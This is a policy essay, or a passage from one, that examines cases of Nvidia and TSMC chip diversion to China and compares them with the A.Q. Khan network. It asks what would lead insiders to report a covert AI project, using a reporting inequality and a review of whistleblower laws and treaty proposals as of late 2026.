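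In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei product and found what looked like a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its finding, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department (Freifeld, 2024). The Japan Times (2024) identified the product as the Ascend 910B, which it described as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company. The TSMC chips had reached Huawei through another Chinese company, Sophgo, according to Tweakers' *Reuters*.

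TSMC, apparently an unwitting supplier, gave a government information about its own customer. No authority had approached it, so this counts as volunteering, but only barely, because TechInsights was about to publish and TSMC would have gained little by keeping quiet.

Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives TSMC more credit, reporting that it alerted the US after receiving a suspicious order that resembled the Huawei processor. TSMC may have spotted the problem itself if that order arrived before TechInsights called, but a Taiwanese official's account in Asia Times makes this less likely. The official said that TSMC began investigating and stopped shipments to a Chinese client after learning that its chips were in a Huawei product. The official traced the matter back no further than 11 October.

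Although TSMC had reported the breach, the United States was considering a penalty of $1 billion or more against the company, according to a later Reuters report relayed by Tweakers.

The US Commerce Department says it discovered suspicious activity involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, through its own "proactive monitoring." The department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia, the American chip designer, for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Neither department has announced charges. Journalists investigating Megaspeed claimed in October 2025 that it had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation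 into Singapore company*. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

The departments did not explain what the monitoring consisted of, and it could in principle have included a tip. They were also defending themselves, since they issued the statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. Other accounts of the investigation are much less flattering. The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* cites unnamed people who said that Nvidia's general counsel called the official in charge of export controls about the case in late summer 2025. In the following weeks, the official's staff needed his approval before contacting Nvidia. Late that year, the Justice Department asked the staff to pause their work. The agency replied that it handles all enforcement "strictly by the book", and prosecutors may have had ordinary reasons for wanting the case to themselves,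 so the delay is as hard for outsiders to interpret as the one over Khan.

### An anonymous tip in Singapore

On 26 February 2025 Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. They suspected that local companies had lied to American server makers about who would use the servers, which then went to Malaysia and perhaps further. CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized in connection with Nvidia chip movement* reports that the first charges against two of the men involved about US$250 million, and those against a third about US$140 million. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The newest charges concern 917 servers worth more than US$100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, though the authorities do not claim that every server held Nvidia chips. Alan Wei and the three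 accused companies he ran are contesting all the charges against them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

In the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister says the case began when the authorities received an anonymous tip-off, which did not come from the United States or any other government.

News organisations have described the origin of the case differently. CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* says the raids followed media reports about intermediaries in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* says the case came to light after an American investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had evaded the chip restrictions. The minister was in the best position to know, although he also wanted to show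 that Singapore was enforcing its own laws and not acting on Washington's orders. The accounts are compatible if the publicity about DeepSeek, which began in January 2025, prompted somebody to write in.

The tip is the closest these cases come to an insider exposing a scheme unprompted, but nobody has said publicly who sent it. It could have come from an employee of one of the accused companies, a competitor or a bank. The server makers' staff may also have had suspicions. Fortune (2025) repeated a report from the previous December that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether their customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought.

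### The pallets in New Jersey

Operation Gatekeeper, a US prosecution, has the best public record of insiders giving information about a smuggling scheme. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, which a prosecutor described as the first conviction in an AI diversion case (KEDT, 2025, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*). According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Two Commerce Department agents set out the evidence, one against Yuan (Fox, 2025, *CRIMINAL COMPLAINT*) and the other against Gong (O'Neill, 2025, *CRIMINAL COMPLAINT*).

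Agents were already investigating the scheme on 10 May 2025, when they interviewed a representative of a logistics company that stored and moved the goods. They learned that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, agents went there, one of them undercover, and saw workers covering Nvidia labels with labels for a company that probably did not exist. The government then detained the chips.

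Detaining the chips exposed more of the people involved. The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million for their release, provided that someone inspected them first. At least four of the six inspectors who came worked for Yuan's company. The agents learned this by keeping the goods and waiting to see who asked for them, whereas the officers in the BBC China case confronted Libya.

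Three people in the chain gave the agents information:

- The logistics company's representative handed over delivery orders, photographs of the goods and details that helped agents identify the workers. It is unclear whether the representative contacted the agents or they made the first approach.
- One of the workers, whom the complaint calls Engineer-1, talked after his arrest on an immigration charge on 29 May. He said that he had relabelled chips for Gong on four or five occasions.
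- An employee of Yuan's company "was approached by law enforcement", in Fox's words, and agreed to help. The employee received neither money nor leniency in return.

The employee was recruited, as the Tinners were, but was not paid. Fox notes that the employee was applying for permanent residence in the United States, which may have been a reason to agree. Yuan allegedly joined the scheme around 21 May, after agents had found the pallets, so the employee probably helped them build the case against him but did not start the investigation.

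Engineer-1 is the closest counterpart to the machinists at SCOPE, but he understood much more. Gong never told him why the boxes needed new labels, yet he suspected that "it was not a good thing". He knew he was handling Nvidia products and had seen online videos explaining that they could not be exported to China. SCOPE's machinists could not have learned from the news what a centrifuge casing was for. Chip smuggling may therefore have fewer unwitting participants than centrifuge smuggling, at least where the goods are visibly being disguised.

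He reported none of this before his arrest. He had entered the country unlawfully, so going to the authorities would have been a serious risk. He received his instructions through a chat group of 20 to 30 people, some of whom must have known at least as much as he did. Neither complaint mentions any of them alerting the authorities.

The agents also do not explain in their summaries how they first learned of the scheme. KEDT reported in December 2025 that many of the records in Hsu's case were still inaccessible.

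### Charges against people inside a server maker

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that they allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*, servers worth about $510 million went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The alleged scheme also involved outside brokers, executives at the Southeast Asian company, a logistics company and the Chinese customers. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men broke its rules.

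The charges followed an FBI investigation, but prosecutors have not said publicly what started it. It may have been a tip from a colleague. Super Micro's own checks seem an unlikely source, because the defendants allegedly showed the company's auditors dummy servers, and one auditor was at paid entertainment elsewhere when he should have been inspecting them. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun also helped to stage dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection. The officer may have come because the government was already suspicious.

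Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he did so under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will help them. His sentencing is set for September 2027, which would leave time for him to testify, but neither the plea nor the date shows that he has agreed to. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 2 November. Chang was still a fugitive.

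The Super Micro case weakens the idea that a large, reputable supplier will act as a safeguard. Such a supplier may employ honest people who would report a breach, but the people who know most about a big order are the ones selling it. The knowing suppliers in Khan's network mostly owned small firms, whereas prosecutors allege that a board member of a major manufacturer played the same role here.

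Prosecutors also have not said what led them to Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, who was arrested on 1 October 2026. He allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Lui's company shipped 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur, and soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all of them had gone to China.

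If the official passed that email on, a participant may have exposed the shipment. But the sender could equally have been sorting out paperwork without meaning to expose anyone. Malaysia is not enforcing American law, so the official may have had no reason to see the email as a confession.

### Who turned, and when

| Case | Goods and value | People and firms | What first exposed it | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
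| TSMC and Huawei, 2024 | TSMC chips inside Huawei AI processors; value unknown | At least three firms | A product teardown | Volunteered, but only after the teardown |
| Megaspeed, from 2024 | Nvidia chips; about $2 billion, according to press claims | Megaspeed and a subsidiary; no charges announced | Commerce Department monitoring, by its own account | None known |
| Singapore, 2025 | Servers; US$250 million and US$140 million in early charges | Five people and six companies charged | An anonymous tip, by the minister's account | Volunteered, if the sender was a participant |
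| Operation Gatekeeper, 2025 | Nvidia chips; at least $160 million | Three people and one company charged, plus several other firms | Not disclosed | Recruited (Yuan's employee); after arrest (Engineer-1); unclear (logistics representative) |
| Super Micro, 2026 | Servers; $2.5 billion | Three people charged, plus at least two other firms | Not disclosed | None known; one guilty plea after arrest |
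| Lui, 2026 | Servers; more than $300 million | One person charged, plus freight companies | Not disclosed | None known |

A participant may have prompted the discovery of anywhere from zero to five of these cases. The lower figure assumes that an outsider sent the Singapore tip and that prosecutors found the last three schemes without a participant's help. The higher figure assumes that a participant sent the tip, that participants led prosecutors to those three schemes, and that TSMC noticed the suspicious order by itself. Even the higher figure relies on the Commerce Department's account of Megaspeed.

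This set of cases is too small to show how often insiders expose chip smuggling. Suppose that none of the three cases with a stated origin began with an insider. That would happen by chance about one time in 20 even if insiders started 63 per cent of all cases. The set also shares two weaknesses with the estimate from Khan's network: it leaves out undiscovered schemes, and prosecutors may be hiding informants in the cases it includes.

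The chip cases therefore neither confirm nor contradict the Khan pattern, in which most of those who talked did so after arrest. Engineer-1 fits that pattern and Sun may too, but TSMC and Yuan's employee do not. The cases better support a narrower point, that participants tend to talk once somebody else has noticed something. TSMC made its report after TechInsights had found the chip, and the people in Operation Gatekeeper spoke to agents who were already investigating. The Singapore tip may be an exception.

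No customer disclosed the diversion in any of the six cases. Unlike Libya, a Chinese buyer of smuggled chips has no settlement to gain by naming its suppliers, and it would lose access to more chips. This could change under an AI agreement, because the buyer's government would have made a promise and might want to repair its reputation after breaking it.

No case is known to have begun with a customs check, and the inspections in the Super Micro case apparently failed to stop the shipments. Records were more useful. The Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's sales records, and the logistics company had delivery orders for the New Jersey warehouse.

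Some of these diversions were large enough to matter to a covert AI project. Lui's company ordered its 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip if each server held eight chips. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 chips, not far short of the 100,000-chip cluster. The comparison is rough because the Super Micro servers included newer chips that probably cost more. Nobody has shown that one customer received all of those servers.

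The schemes also lasted long enough that a covert project could have installed its servers and finished a training run of several months. Prosecutors date the start of the Gatekeeper, Singapore and Super Micro schemes to October or November 2023, around the time the United States extended its controls to more Nvidia chips. Singapore's police carried out their raids about 15 months later, and American agents reached the New Jersey warehouse after 18 months. The Super Micro charges came after 29 months, though investigators must have known of that scheme earlier.

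## What could bring a participant in a covert AI project to come forward?

Competition authorities routinely offer leniency to get members of secret price-fixing cartels to inform on one another. The first company to report its cartel can escape punishment, while the rest face fines or prosecution. In the United States, that first company can avoid criminal charges. The European Commission waives its fine and only reduces the fines of companies that report later. In return, the company must hand over its evidence, cooperate until the case ends and normally leave the cartel.

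Only one company can be the first to confess, so each has to guess how long the others will keep quiet. A company that feels no remorse and expects no investigation may still confess because it thinks a partner is about to. Leniency could in principle have the same effect on the suppliers and operators of a covert AI project.

### The choice as an inequality

A participant who considers only his own interests will report the project if

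*R* − *L* > *π* − *pF*

Here *R* is the reward for reporting, *L* is the expected cost of retaliation, and *π* is the profit he expects from carrying on. The chance that the authorities catch him if he stays silent is *p*, and *F* is the penalty he would then face.

The formula assumes that an informant escapes the penalty completely. If he still has a chance *q* of punishment after reporting, the left side becomes *R* − *L* − *qF*, and the condition can be rearranged as

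*R* + (*p* − *q*)*F* > *π* + *L*

A harsher penalty encourages a participant to report only if reporting makes him less likely to be punished. If reporting makes punishment more likely, a harsher penalty gives him more reason to keep quiet.

The fear of being second is reflected in *p*, because both investigators and anyone else who reports could expose a silent participant. Suppose the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of finding the project unaided, and nine other people who know about it each have an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. Then *p* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95⁹, or about 43 per cent. If only two other people know, it is about 19 per cent.

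A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A participant expects $1 million in future profit from the project and dreads the penalty as much as losing $5 million. He thinks retaliation for reporting would cost him $500,000, and nobody offers him a reward. If *p*, his chance of being punished if he stays silent, is 10 per cent, silence is worth $500,000 to him and reporting would cost him $500,000, so he stays silent. If *p* is 43 per cent, silence has an expected cost of about $1.2 million, so he reports. But if he thinks the chance of being punished after reporting is more than about 13 per cent, he stays silent even then.

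Leniency can also fail if the participants trust one another to stay loyal, because *p* then stays low and nobody has a reason to hurry to report. Unwitting suppliers don't raise *p* much, since they don't know there is anything to report.

### The Tinners' choice

The Tinners expected to keep the 22.5 million francs Tahir had paid them whether or not they helped the CIA, so the money did not affect their choice. But Wisser and Lerch had to give up millions in earnings from the trade, and a participant who expects similar confiscation has to count his past income as part of the penalty.

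Future income did matter, and by 2003 Tahir was not paying the family properly, so *π* was smaller than their earlier earnings would suggest. The CIA offered at least $1 million. Officers who already knew about the family's business would also have made *p* look high, which fits the Swiss judges' finding that the Tinners were afraid to refuse. The family hoped that helping would protect them from punishment, so they presumably thought *q* was low. They were wrong, and the brothers spent years in custody. A supplier who knows this will put *q* higher than they did.

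There is no sign that the Tinners were trying to reach the CIA before another supplier did. The closest parallel came after the arrests in South Africa, when Meyer agreed within about two weeks to testify against Wisser and Geiges, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him. Wisser held out for three years and lost much of his money. But police had found the enrichment plant in Meyer's factory before he agreed to testify. The Khan case supports the idea that fear and unpaid bills make people cooperate, but it offers hardly any evidence that competition to be first would have exposed the network.

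### Laws and proposals in late 2026

No AI agreement of this kind exists, so nobody can offer leniency for breaching one. But several existing and proposed measures would affect people who know about smuggled chips or dangerous AI work.

| Measure | Who would report | What it would do for them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act (US) | Anyone with new information about an export violation, including foreigners | Pay 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected; protect their jobs | Passed the Senate in May; no House vote reported |
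| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Protect them from retaliation, without a reward | Pending in the Senate |
| Chip Security Act (US) | Chip makers, which would have to report signs of diversion | Nothing, since reporting would be a duty | Due to join the annual defence bill |
| AI Act Whistleblower Tool (EU) | People who work with or for certain AI providers | Let them report anonymously | Open since November 2025 |
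| California's AI safety law | Some employees of AI developers | Protect them from retaliation | In force |
| A proposed treaty on superintelligence | Anyone who knows of hidden chips or banned research | Protect them, and perhaps pay them | A researchers' draft |

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* comes closest to a reward for exposing covert AI compute. Senators passed it unanimously (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy). The Senate's version was still waiting in the House in June (*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, a law firm's post on Whistleblower.law, 2026).

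The whistleblower bill's supporters may soon run out of time. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 4 December) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence package. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also did not include the whistleblower bill in its list of chip provisions under discussion.

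The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has moved more slowly. Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored it (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). He tried to pass it without a formal vote in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but it was still pending on 5 November.

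### Whom to tell

Khan's colleagues had no independent authority in Pakistan to approach, and Frits Veerman reported his suspicions to an employer that had its own reasons to fear them. Employees of a covert state project would face both problems. They could go to a foreign intelligence service, but their own government would probably treat that as espionage.

An AI agreement could create a body that participants in any country may lawfully contact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty in the table, includes an "Information Consolidation" division to combine governments' own intelligence with information from the treaty's monitoring. It says this division must be trustworthy enough for every party to give it information. That would be hard, since the United States and China would each worry that the other had people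 inside it.

The European Commission's AI Office runs a whistleblower channel, which is a limited example of how an authority above national governments can receive reports. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it in any official EU language (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An engineer who distrusted his own government could report to the AI Office instead.

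But the tool would do little to expose a hidden cluster. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the tool covers providers of general-purpose models and AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A freight agent with no connection to such a company would have to use a separate complaints channel. The AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government would probably describe its secret project that way.

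The Khan case supports having an outside channel, but it can't show that people would use one. The IAEA already existed in Khan's time, and no employee of his laboratory is known to have contacted it.

### Money

The Tinners' case suggests that money is most effective at persuading people to come forward when they are losing their other income. Under the American chip bill, the Commerce Department would decide whether to make an award, and the informant would receive a share of the fine only after the government had collected it, which could take years. A supplier with unpaid bills might need the money at once, but paying informants before checking their information would encourage them to make it up.

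The rewards could still be very large. If the United States had collected the $1 billion penalty it was considering against TSMC, and a qualifying informant had exposed the breach, the reward would have been between $100 million and $300 million. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, expects in its *Issue Brief* that new penalties will cover the programme's costs. It cites the American securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which the sponsors used as a model for the bill and which helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

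This way of paying informants works only if the offender is solvent and within reach of American law. A broker's shell company may have no money left when investigators arrive, and a foreign government running its own covert project would not pay a Commerce Department fine. Informants on the most dangerous projects could therefore receive nothing. A treaty body would need its own budget for rewards, and the superintelligence treaty proposal warns that states may see such payments as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

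AI researchers may also have much more to lose than a machinist or a warehouse worker. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An award under the chip bill would replace a loss of that size only if the government collected a fine of about $7 million to $20 million, depending on the informant's share.

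### Immunity in more than one country

The CIA could not protect the Tinners from Swiss prosecutors, and an informant on a covert AI project could need promises from several governments not to prosecute. Someone who helped move servers from the United States through Singapore to Malaysia, for example, might have broken the law in all three countries.

The American chip bill doesn't provide immunity even in the United States, so a smuggler who gave the Commerce Department a strong case against his partners could still be prosecuted. With some exceptions, the bill also rules out awards for information obtained by committing a crime, and it is unclear whether this would cover what a smuggler learned by smuggling. The department could share his identity with foreign police if they gave assurances that they would keep it confidential. That could help stop a shipment, but it would also give those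 police the name of a suspect.

An AI agreement could do more by requiring every party to honour the treaty body's promises of leniency. Governments would have to write this requirement into their own law beforehand, because prosecutors and courts in many countries do not take instructions from diplomats. Where they cannot, an informant could plead guilty at home in exchange for a reduced sentence, as Albright and Rietz think the Tinners should have done. This would lower *F* but not eliminate it.

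Governments would also have to decide whether the people who organised the breach could qualify. Competition authorities often refuse full immunity to a company that forced others into a cartel. Applying a similar rule to organisers would be a mistake, because it could exclude people like Tahir, who was among the guiltiest in Khan's network but had an unusually complete knowledge of it. The chip bill excludes people on several American sanctions and trade blacklists, so someone in Tahir's position probably could not have claimed a reward after the 2009 sanctions.

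### Protecting the source

The German press began describing Urs Tinner as an informant about a year after Khan's confession. He was easy to suspect because only he and Tahir were said to know where SCOPE's parts went after Dubai. Any informant is in more danger when few people could have known what he reported.

Authorities can reduce that danger by finding a second source for the same facts. Satellites reportedly followed SCOPE's containers to Dubai, so officials could have explained the seizure of the BBC China without mentioning anyone at the factory. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that public statements and confidential documents from companies that supply data centres could help reveal hidden sites. If inspectors learned from an insider which supplier's records to request, they could confront a government with the records alone. Routine interviews would also protect informants,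 because they would be interviewed like other employees.

Under the chip bill, an informant could stay anonymous and send the report through a lawyer, although the Commerce Department could insist on a name before paying an award. The department would have to reveal the informant's identity to a defendant if a public case required it. A government can't always both protect its sources and punish everyone they expose. American secrecy about the Khan investigation, for example, may have helped Gotthard Lerch get a lenient settlement.

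Dismissal is a more ordinary kind of retaliation. The chip bill would let an employee dismissed for reporting sue for reinstatement, twice the lost pay and legal costs. It would apply to any employer, including a logistics company or a server maker. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover people at AI companies who report a breach of federal law or a failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from speaking to the government.

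Such laws can have gaps that an informant discovers too late. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the state's AI safety law reduced the number of people it covers. In Europe, legal protection for users of the EU's AI whistleblower tool would start only in August 2026, about eight months after the tool opened (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*). Retaliation is also difficult to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

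### When to act, and whom to approach

The Khan case supports waiting while the authorities have only fragments of information, but not after the participants start destroying evidence or passing on things that nobody can take back, such as a trained AI model.

The authorities would therefore have much less time to respond to a covert AI project. Under the chip bill, the Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and then a "reasonable" time to investigate. A crew installing 125 servers a day would install 7,500 in those 60 days, more than half of a 100,000-chip cluster. A treaty body would do better to decide within days whether to ask for an inspection. It could still watch chips in a warehouse for a few months to see who collects them, as long as nobody can use them there.

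Delay also raises *L*, because each week the authorities wait is another week in which the informant's partners might discover him. People thinking about reporting will want some assurance that the authorities won't leave them inside indefinitely.

The chip bill would reward only people who come forward without being asked by an official. This rule saves the government from paying for answers it could have obtained by asking, but it excludes most of the useful informants in the cases so far. The Tinners would have received nothing if the CIA approached them first, as it probably did. Neither the employee of Benlin Yuan's company, whom American agents approached, nor the engineer who talked after his arrest in New Jersey would have qualified. TSMC would not qualify because the rewards are for individuals. The sender of the anonymous tip in Singapore might have qualified if the information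 had gone to the American government.

A reporting programme should therefore include people whose job is to find and approach participants. The record of Khan's network supports this measure more strongly than any other on the list, because the only suppliers who helped before exposure had probably been recruited. An approach also changes a participant's reasoning more than a website can, since an officer who already knows about the shipments makes *p* look high. Someone who refuses may warn the others, so officers would do best to start with people who are in debt or in dispute with the project, and to have enough evidence to make refusing look risky.

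### What to offer a government

A buyer government can reveal the whole scheme, but it will want something in return. Libya received lenient treatment from the IAEA and an end to American trade sanctions.

An AI agreement could set out such terms in advance. A government that disclosed a breach, named its suppliers and surrendered the chips involved would keep its access to lawful chips and avoid further penalties. The terms should be better for a government that confesses before inspectors find anything, but not so generous that a government can cheat, keep a copy of the model it trained and then confess without penalty.

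The promise also has to last. Gaddafi complained within a year that Libya had received too little, and in 2011 rebels supported by NATO air strikes overthrew him. Other leaders may conclude that he should have kept his weapons. A large AI power would be less interested in a bargain like Libya's, because other governments would have less to offer it.

### False reports

A rival state could plant a report to get inspectors into a sensitive site, and a disgruntled employee could make one up. The chip bill addresses the second problem, but its measures wouldn't deter a foreign intelligence service. It requires anyone who wants an award to submit information under penalty of perjury, removes protection from retaliation for people who knowingly lie, and lets the Commerce Department stop accepting reports from someone who has sent several that weren't credible.

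The better safeguard is to treat a report as a reason to investigate. The opposition group that revealed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002 was hostile to the government, but inspectors could visit Natanz and test the dust themselves. Inspectors could similarly check a claim about a hidden data centre against power supplies, building records and what they found inside. Investigating a false report would still take time and might expose lawful secrets, so a treaty body would need some evidence before demanding an intrusive inspection.

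Participants may also suspect that the reporting channel is fake. Iraqi officials thought Khan's 1990 offer might be a sting, and a researcher in a secret laboratory could reasonably fear that his own government had set up the website for reporting the project.

### Families, and suppliers with nothing to tell

Some governments would punish an informant's relatives. This threat makes *L* in the inequality so large that no plausible reward could outweigh it. The Khan case is no guide here, because the Tinners lived in Switzerland and nobody is known to have threatened their family. A foreign government could offer to resettle an informant with his close relatives, but getting them all out of the country could give him away. For information about such a state's project, foreign suppliers and their records are a more realistic source than its own researchers.

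Many of those suppliers would be unwitting, and rewards cannot draw out information that people do not know they have. A duty to report may work better. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* explains that the Act would require chip manufacturers to share credible information about possible diversion and would have the Commerce Department introduce ways to verify where chips are. A chip maker that ignored an odd order would then risk a penalty. But the duty would fall on chip manufacturers, while much of the suspicious behaviour in the known cases happened among brokers, warehouses and server sellers.

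*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblowers and interviews will be critical if governments need to verify an agreement soon, because neither requires new technology. Interviews suit unwitting suppliers better than whistleblowing does, because a supplier can answer an inspector's questions without suspecting anyone. For example, an inspector can ask a transformer salesman where he delivered his largest orders.

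### People who believe in the project

A participant who thinks his country needs the forbidden AI will value the project's success for its own sake. That adds to the right side of the inequality, and money may not change his mind. A government could select such people for a secret project and keep sceptics out. Khan's colleagues in Pakistan's weapons programme may have felt similarly about the bomb.

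According to the draft superintelligence treaty, belief can also lead people to come forward, because those who do banned research may come to fear what they are building. Some support for this comes from ordinary AI companies. Sayidali and colleagues report that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn the public about advanced AI. But they were speaking publicly in democracies about legal work. A researcher in a covert project would need the same doubts and would face a far greater risk. The electricians and server technicians around him might never have shared his belief, so an officer looking for someone to approach would probably do better to start with them.
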